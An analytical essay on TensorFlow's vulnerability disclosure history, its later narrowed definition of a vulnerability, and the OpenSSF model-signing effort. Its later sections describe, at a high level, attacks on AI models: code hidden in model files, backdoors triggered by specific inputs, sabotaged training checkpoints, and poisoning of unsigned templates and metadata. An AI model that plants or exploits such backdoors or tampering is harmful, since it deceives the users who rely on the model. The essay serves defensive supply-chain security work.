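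`SdcaOptimizer`, for example, an op for training linear models, fails a CHECK and stops the process if certain inputs do not have exactly two dimensions. The bug has a score of 7.5 on stack.watch, although an outsider would rarely have access to a training op. A crash in an average-pooling op has the same score, which vuln.today explains by calling the bug "remotely exploitable", with no authentication required. That is true only if an application passes a stranger's arguments to the op. Anyone who gives a library bug a general score has to assume something about the applications that use the library, and these scores are based on the worst case.

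Severity ratings also differ between databases. Arch Linux, another Linux distribution, rates a flaw in `SparseAdd` (CVE-2021-29609) as critical, while Exploit Intel shows a score of 5.3, which is medium. Arch Linux rates CVE-2021-37662, in the boosted trees code, as low, while Exploit Intel shows a score of 7.1, which is high. A company that sorts its updates by severity would handle these two bugs in opposite orders depending on which database it used.

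Every entry created work for people who depended on TensorFlow. IBM's *Security Bulletin* warned customers that Watson Discovery, its document-search product, contained a version of TensorFlow with an out-of-bounds read. In the forum thread *Versioning of CVE patches*, a user of TensorFlow 2.7.2 noticed that an advisory listed this version as patched. The user compared the code and found that the fix had arrived in 2.7.4. The project corrected the mistake, but until then anyone who trusted the advisory could have kept running a vulnerable version.

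Some advisories gave users almost nothing to act on. In *Backport fix for CVE-2022-23593 to 2.7.x release?*, a user asked about an advisory that listed 2.8.0 as both the only affected version and the version with the fix. The reply was that 2.7 did not have the bug and needed no patch. If 2.8.0 already contained the fix, the bug had probably existed only in pre-release versions.

There is little sign that attackers exploited these vulnerabilities. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, a database page, lists 432 TensorFlow CVEs since 2019, none of which is in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. It also lists 260 with a public exploit, but that figure may include the short crash examples that the project put in its advisories. The absence of TensorFlow CVEs from the government catalogue is only modest evidence of safety, since a company whose internal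 model server crashes may never find out why, or tell anyone.

One reason to publish every bug was that the fixes were already public. Attackers could read them in the code, while ordinary users would not know that they needed to update. The project also could not tell which applications exposed which ops, and separating harmless crashes from dangerous ones takes time. In CIRCL's *CVE-2021-41206* (2021), the project reports that several ops failed to check the shapes of their tensors. Depending on the op, this could cause a crash or a read or write outside the reserved memory. The team had found these errors while working on something else and had no examples that triggered them. Working out the exact danger of each would have taken longer than adding the checks.

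The published details also helped other developers. In `BandedTriangularSolve`, a helper function checked the inputs with a macro called `OP_REQUIRES`. When a check fails, this macro records an error and returns from the current function, which here was only the helper. The kernel did not look for the recorded error and continued with the bad input. GCVE (2021) describes a different problem in `RaggedTensorToTensor`, which checked its input with DCHECK, a macro that does nothing in the version users install. In both cases the code appeared to check its input, so a reviewer could easily miss the problem. The IvySyn fuzzer uses inputs based on earlier TensorFlow CVEs, which would not have been available if the project had fixed its bugs quietly.

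The main objection is that the important bugs were hard to find among the rest. The January 2022 notice covered 59 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, and a company without time to study them all had to rely on scores that were often misleading. The number of bugs also took up the team's time, because even a minor crash needed an advisory, a CVE number and copies of the fix for several versions. The project eventually settled the matter by changing its definition of a vulnerability. Under the later policy, memory corruption in an op counts as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-grade model.

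Publishing the bugs was still the better choice while the broad definition applied, but the project did not need so many separate advisories. It could have grouped the minor crashes in each release by cause, as it did with the division by zero in most convolution ops. Users would have received the same information in far fewer alerts.

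## The narrower definition of a vulnerability and the turn to signed models

In early 2022 TensorFlow published an advisory on a crash, CVE-2022-23565, that should have been of little interest to an attacker under the project's own rules. To trigger it, someone had to edit a SavedModel on disk so that it defined an attribute of an op twice. (An attribute is a setting, such as the type of data the op works on.) An assertion then failed and the process stopped. Exploit Intel lists five more CVEs from the same release that depend on an altered SavedModel.

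TensorFlow treats models as programs, so such a crash matters mainly to a service that runs several customers' models in one process, where one bad file would stop them all.

### What counts as a vulnerability now

Under its current SECURITY.md, TensorFlow recognises a bug as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use that the policy describes as safe, which excludes running an untrusted model without a sandbox. Memory corruption in an op therefore counts only if an attacker can exploit it through the inputs they send to "production-grade, benign models".

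TensorFlow now asks anyone reporting memory corruption to demonstrate an exploit against one of the models that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published on TensorFlow Hub. In 2022 a short Python call with the position (−1, −1) was enough to demonstrate a vulnerability in `SparseCountSparseOutput`, the op with seven advisories. Today a reporter would have to find a published model that contains the op and an input that makes the model pass the op a negative position. Most models that use sparse tensors probably compute the positions themselves and never produce a negative one.

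Direct calls like that one run in eager mode, where TensorFlow skips the shape inference functions that work out the shape of an op's output in advance. Some of these functions also check the arguments. The project accepts the missing checks because an attacker would need control of the model to exploit them, and it advises against serving models in eager mode. It also no longer counts a model bringing down a shared server as a vulnerability. It expects operators to handle that themselves, for example with rate limits and monitors that restart broken servers.

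TensorFlow lists the input formats it considers safe to accept from untrusted sources: PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, RAW, RAW_PADDED, CSV and PROTO. Users should process everything else in a sandbox. JPEG is not on the list, so a service that lets people upload JPEG photos may fall outside the project's definition of safe use. TensorFlow bases the list on the "security history" of the libraries that read these formats. A format can be listed despite past vulnerabilities, since the project published advisories on BMP and GIF files in 2018 and on PNG files in 2022.

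The policy is less clear about crashes that don't corrupt memory. If a malformed PNG crashes a harmless model in this way, the crash seems to count as a vulnerability under the general rule, but the sentence about ops mentions only memory corruption.

The new definition fits the rule about models much better than the old one did, because it depends on who can trigger a bug. But if a company's private model exposes an op that no model on TensorFlow Hub exposes, the company may now never hear about a bug in that op.

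### When the rule changed

TensorFlow's policy has no date or author, but other evidence suggests it dates from the middle of 2023. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* lists several bugs fixed in version 2.12, released that March. One is a segfault in the op `Bincount` when an argument has the wrong shape. Another is a crash that happens only if someone builds a TensorFlow Lite model with fewer than one input channel. Neither looks like a bug in a benign, production-grade model, so the broad definition probably still applied.

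In August 2023 psmoros (2023), who runs a community of vulnerability researchers, asked the developers of Keras how to report a bug privately. By late September a participant in the discussion had told the developers they could "similarly" direct users to Google Bug Hunters, Google's general reporting form. This suggests that TensorFlow had already switched from its own email address to the form. TensorFlow may have adopted the narrower definition at the same time, although no one mentions it there.

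There is no evidence of who made the change. Maruseac had moved to another team at Google by October 2023 and may or may not have been involved.

### Fewer advisories, but not necessarily fewer bugs

The project published 20 advisories in 2023, down from 170 in 2022. The 2023 total was smaller than any single batch from 2022, and very few TensorFlow CVEs have appeared since.

This is weak evidence that the code has improved. The team's fixes must have removed many bugs, but people kept reporting the same kinds of crash. The *tensorflow / tensorflow* page on huntr, a site that pays for vulnerability reports, lists two reports from February 2024 about a null pointer in `split_v` and an arithmetic error in `BatchMatMul`. Both have a "high" severity label but ended as "informative", with no CVE. In 2022, a report about an insecure temporary file earned its author a CVE and $75. huntr's reviewers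 may have closed the 2024 reports, and some reports of this kind are wrong. Still, the number of advisories can't show how many bugs remain when most crashes no longer qualify for one.

Google also became less willing to treat malicious model files as a security problem in its own software. In June 2024 the AI security company HiddenLayer reported a way to hide code in a model file so that it ran when TensorFlow Probability, a companion library for statistics, loaded the file. According to HiddenLayer's *Tensorflow Probability Security Advisory Report* (2024), Google replied three days later that the risk did not meet its threshold and that HiddenLayer was free to publish. Three years earlier, the YAML bug in Keras, which also let a model description run hidden code, had received a CVE with a critical score.

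Google continued to take attacks on TensorFlow's own releases seriously. The security company Praetorian found that an attacker could use a malicious pull request (a proposed change to the code) to compromise the machines that build TensorFlow, and then tamper with the versions that users download. Following the rules in SECURITY.md would not have stopped users from installing a tampered version. Google accepted this as a critical vulnerability.

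llama.cpp, a popular open-source program written largely in C++ for running language models, has since made a similar change. In January 2026 its maintainers merged a change by ngxson (2026), in *security*, that narrows "the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". The two projects may have had different reasons.

### People do load strangers' models

The obvious objection to TensorFlow's rule is that people run untrusted models all the time, and calling this unsafe doesn't stop them. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, hosted more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

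Zhu and colleagues showed how much an attacker can do with such a model without exploiting a memory bug. They identified 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15 that remain in a saved model, and used large language models to classify what each could do. Their undetected attacks, which they call TensorAbuse, used only 20 of these functions.

TensorFlow's policy recommends running such models in a sandbox because "there are no good ways to detect malicious models". TensorAbuse supports this advice as well as the objection. Fixing memory errors will not prevent an attack that uses functions that work as intended, but a sandbox limits the damage even when a scanner misses the attack. However, the advice depends on users reading the policy and doing the extra work. It also doesn't help them choose between a model from a company they trust and one from somebody pretending to be that company.

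### From TensorFlow to the supply chain

Maruseac's next job was closer to this last problem. By October 2023 he was in Google's Open Source Security Team, working mainly on GUAC, a tool that maps the components in a piece of software. He went on to chair the AI working group and the model signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, according to his biography in the 2025 launch post. By July 2026, when he appeared on an OpenSSF podcast, he had moved to OpenAI to work on security and privacy.

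He comes closest to linking this work with TensorFlow in a post on Google's security blog. Security Boulevard's *AI needs transparency* (2023) credits the post to Maruseac, Sarah Meiklejohn and Mark Lodato. Google (2023) argues that "since models are programs", many allow the same code-execution attacks as conventional software, and that inspecting a model isn't enough to tell whether someone has added harmful behaviour. The first point repeats TensorFlow's old rule in nearly the same words, but the post doesn't mention TensorFlow and its remedy is different. Google recommends signatures that identify a model's publisher and signed records of how the model was made. It adds that users who learn of a vulnerability in a framework could use these records to quickly find the models they need to retrain.

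*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), which Maruseac co-wrote, cites TensorFlow's security guide among the documents that warn about running arbitrary models. It adds that few specific protections exist, and it counts training a model with a vulnerable version of a framework as a supply-chain risk.

In his other public accounts, Maruseac mentions the two jobs without connecting them. The abstract of his 2023 PackagingCon talk with a colleague compares training a model to building software, and TensorFlow security appears only in his biography. Although he doesn't say so, it is reasonable to infer that working on a project that warned users about strangers' models made him want to give them a way to check where a model came from.

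### How model signing works

Signing a model lets users check that they have the files the publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte changes. The publisher then signs the list of hashes with a private key and puts the signature next to the model. Before using the model, the user hashes the files again, compares the results with the list, and checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher.

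Managing keys is a nuisance, which may be one reason older signing schemes did badly. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used its existing signing feature. Their own library supports ordinary keys, but the recommended method is Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and receives a certificate that links this identity to a new key. The certificate typically expires after about 10 minutes, and the publisher never needs the key again.

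Sigstore also records each signature in a public, append-only log, which publishers can watch for signatures they didn't make. The log won't stop an attacker who takes over a publisher's account from signing a malicious model, but the attack will leave a public trace. The log also makes it hard for a model hub to give one targeted user a different version of a model from everyone else's.

The main cost is reading and hashing the files, which can be enormous. The library can split a large file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, normally of 1 GB each, hash every chunk, and then hash the joined results:

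H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds to hash and sign a 30 GB version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. The largest version, at nearly 2.3 TB, took 32 minutes. Signing itself added less than a second in both cases. For most publishers this is little extra work, especially compared with training.

Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the library through OpenSSF in April 2025. It broke compatibility for some early adopters by dropping a test format they had started using. OpenSSF then published a separate specification so that developers could write compatible tools in languages other than Python.

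On the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac described the adoption of model signing so far. Since April, apparently of 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it releases on its own hub. On Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing data and models, the upload software creates the signature and the site checks it. In a case study, OpenSSF calls the work with Kaggle an experiment.

Users are further behind, and many signatures may go unchecked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually check signatures automatically and refuse to load a model that fails.

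### What a signature leaves open

Maruseac's main argument for signing is that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. "You will discover that only when you execute the model", he said on the podcast. This is a good argument against relying on inspection, but he overestimates what execution reveals. Google (2025) explains in its post on the release that an attacker can add a backdoor that only specific inputs trigger, so someone could run the model for months without noticing anything.

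The argument is also weaker for a model's code than for its weights. A scanner can search a TensorFlow graph for operations that write files, and a better scanner than the ones Zhu's team tried might catch more.

If nobody can recognise a malicious model, nobody can be sure that a signed model is safe. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that signing alone gives users no information about what a model does or how it was produced. A dishonest publisher can put a valid signature on a malicious model. Google promises in its post that users can trust a signed model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, but this is true only if the people who trained the model are also trustworthy.

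Maruseac mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering a checkpoint, from which training then resumed. Signing only the final model would not detect this, because the signature would cover the sabotaged weights. Signing each checkpoint and verifying it before training resumes would catch this attack, but not changes to the training code.

Signing is more useful against impostors. Maruseac described security researchers who uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face under the name Llama. They would have needed access to Meta's identity to sign the models as Meta. Because they could have signed as themselves, users still have to check who signed a model as well as whether it is signed.

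A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and metadata, which affect how an application uses the model. An attacker can change these files without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack. The OpenSSF library can do this, since it treats a model as a directory of files, but publishers have to include every file.

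Quantization is harder to handle. To run a language model on an ordinary computer, people usually round its weights to fewer bits, for example from 16 to 4. This changes the file's bytes, so the original signature no longer applies. Often someone other than the publisher does the rounding. That person can sign the new file, but users can then verify only who made it, not whether it was made from the signed model without other changes.

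A user could check by repeating the quantization and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded model repositories in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses. None recorded everything needed to repeat the process exactly. All omitted the build environment, including the compiler and its floating-point settings, which can change how the software rounds the weights.

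Part of the problem is missing records. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the main 4-bit files from the published information. After they added the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files bit for bit.

Maruseac wants the next version of the signature format to include signed statements about a model's history, such as that model B is a quantized copy of model A. This would at least make somebody accountable for the statement. But someone who tampered with the copy could sign the same statement, so users would still need the build details to check the claim.
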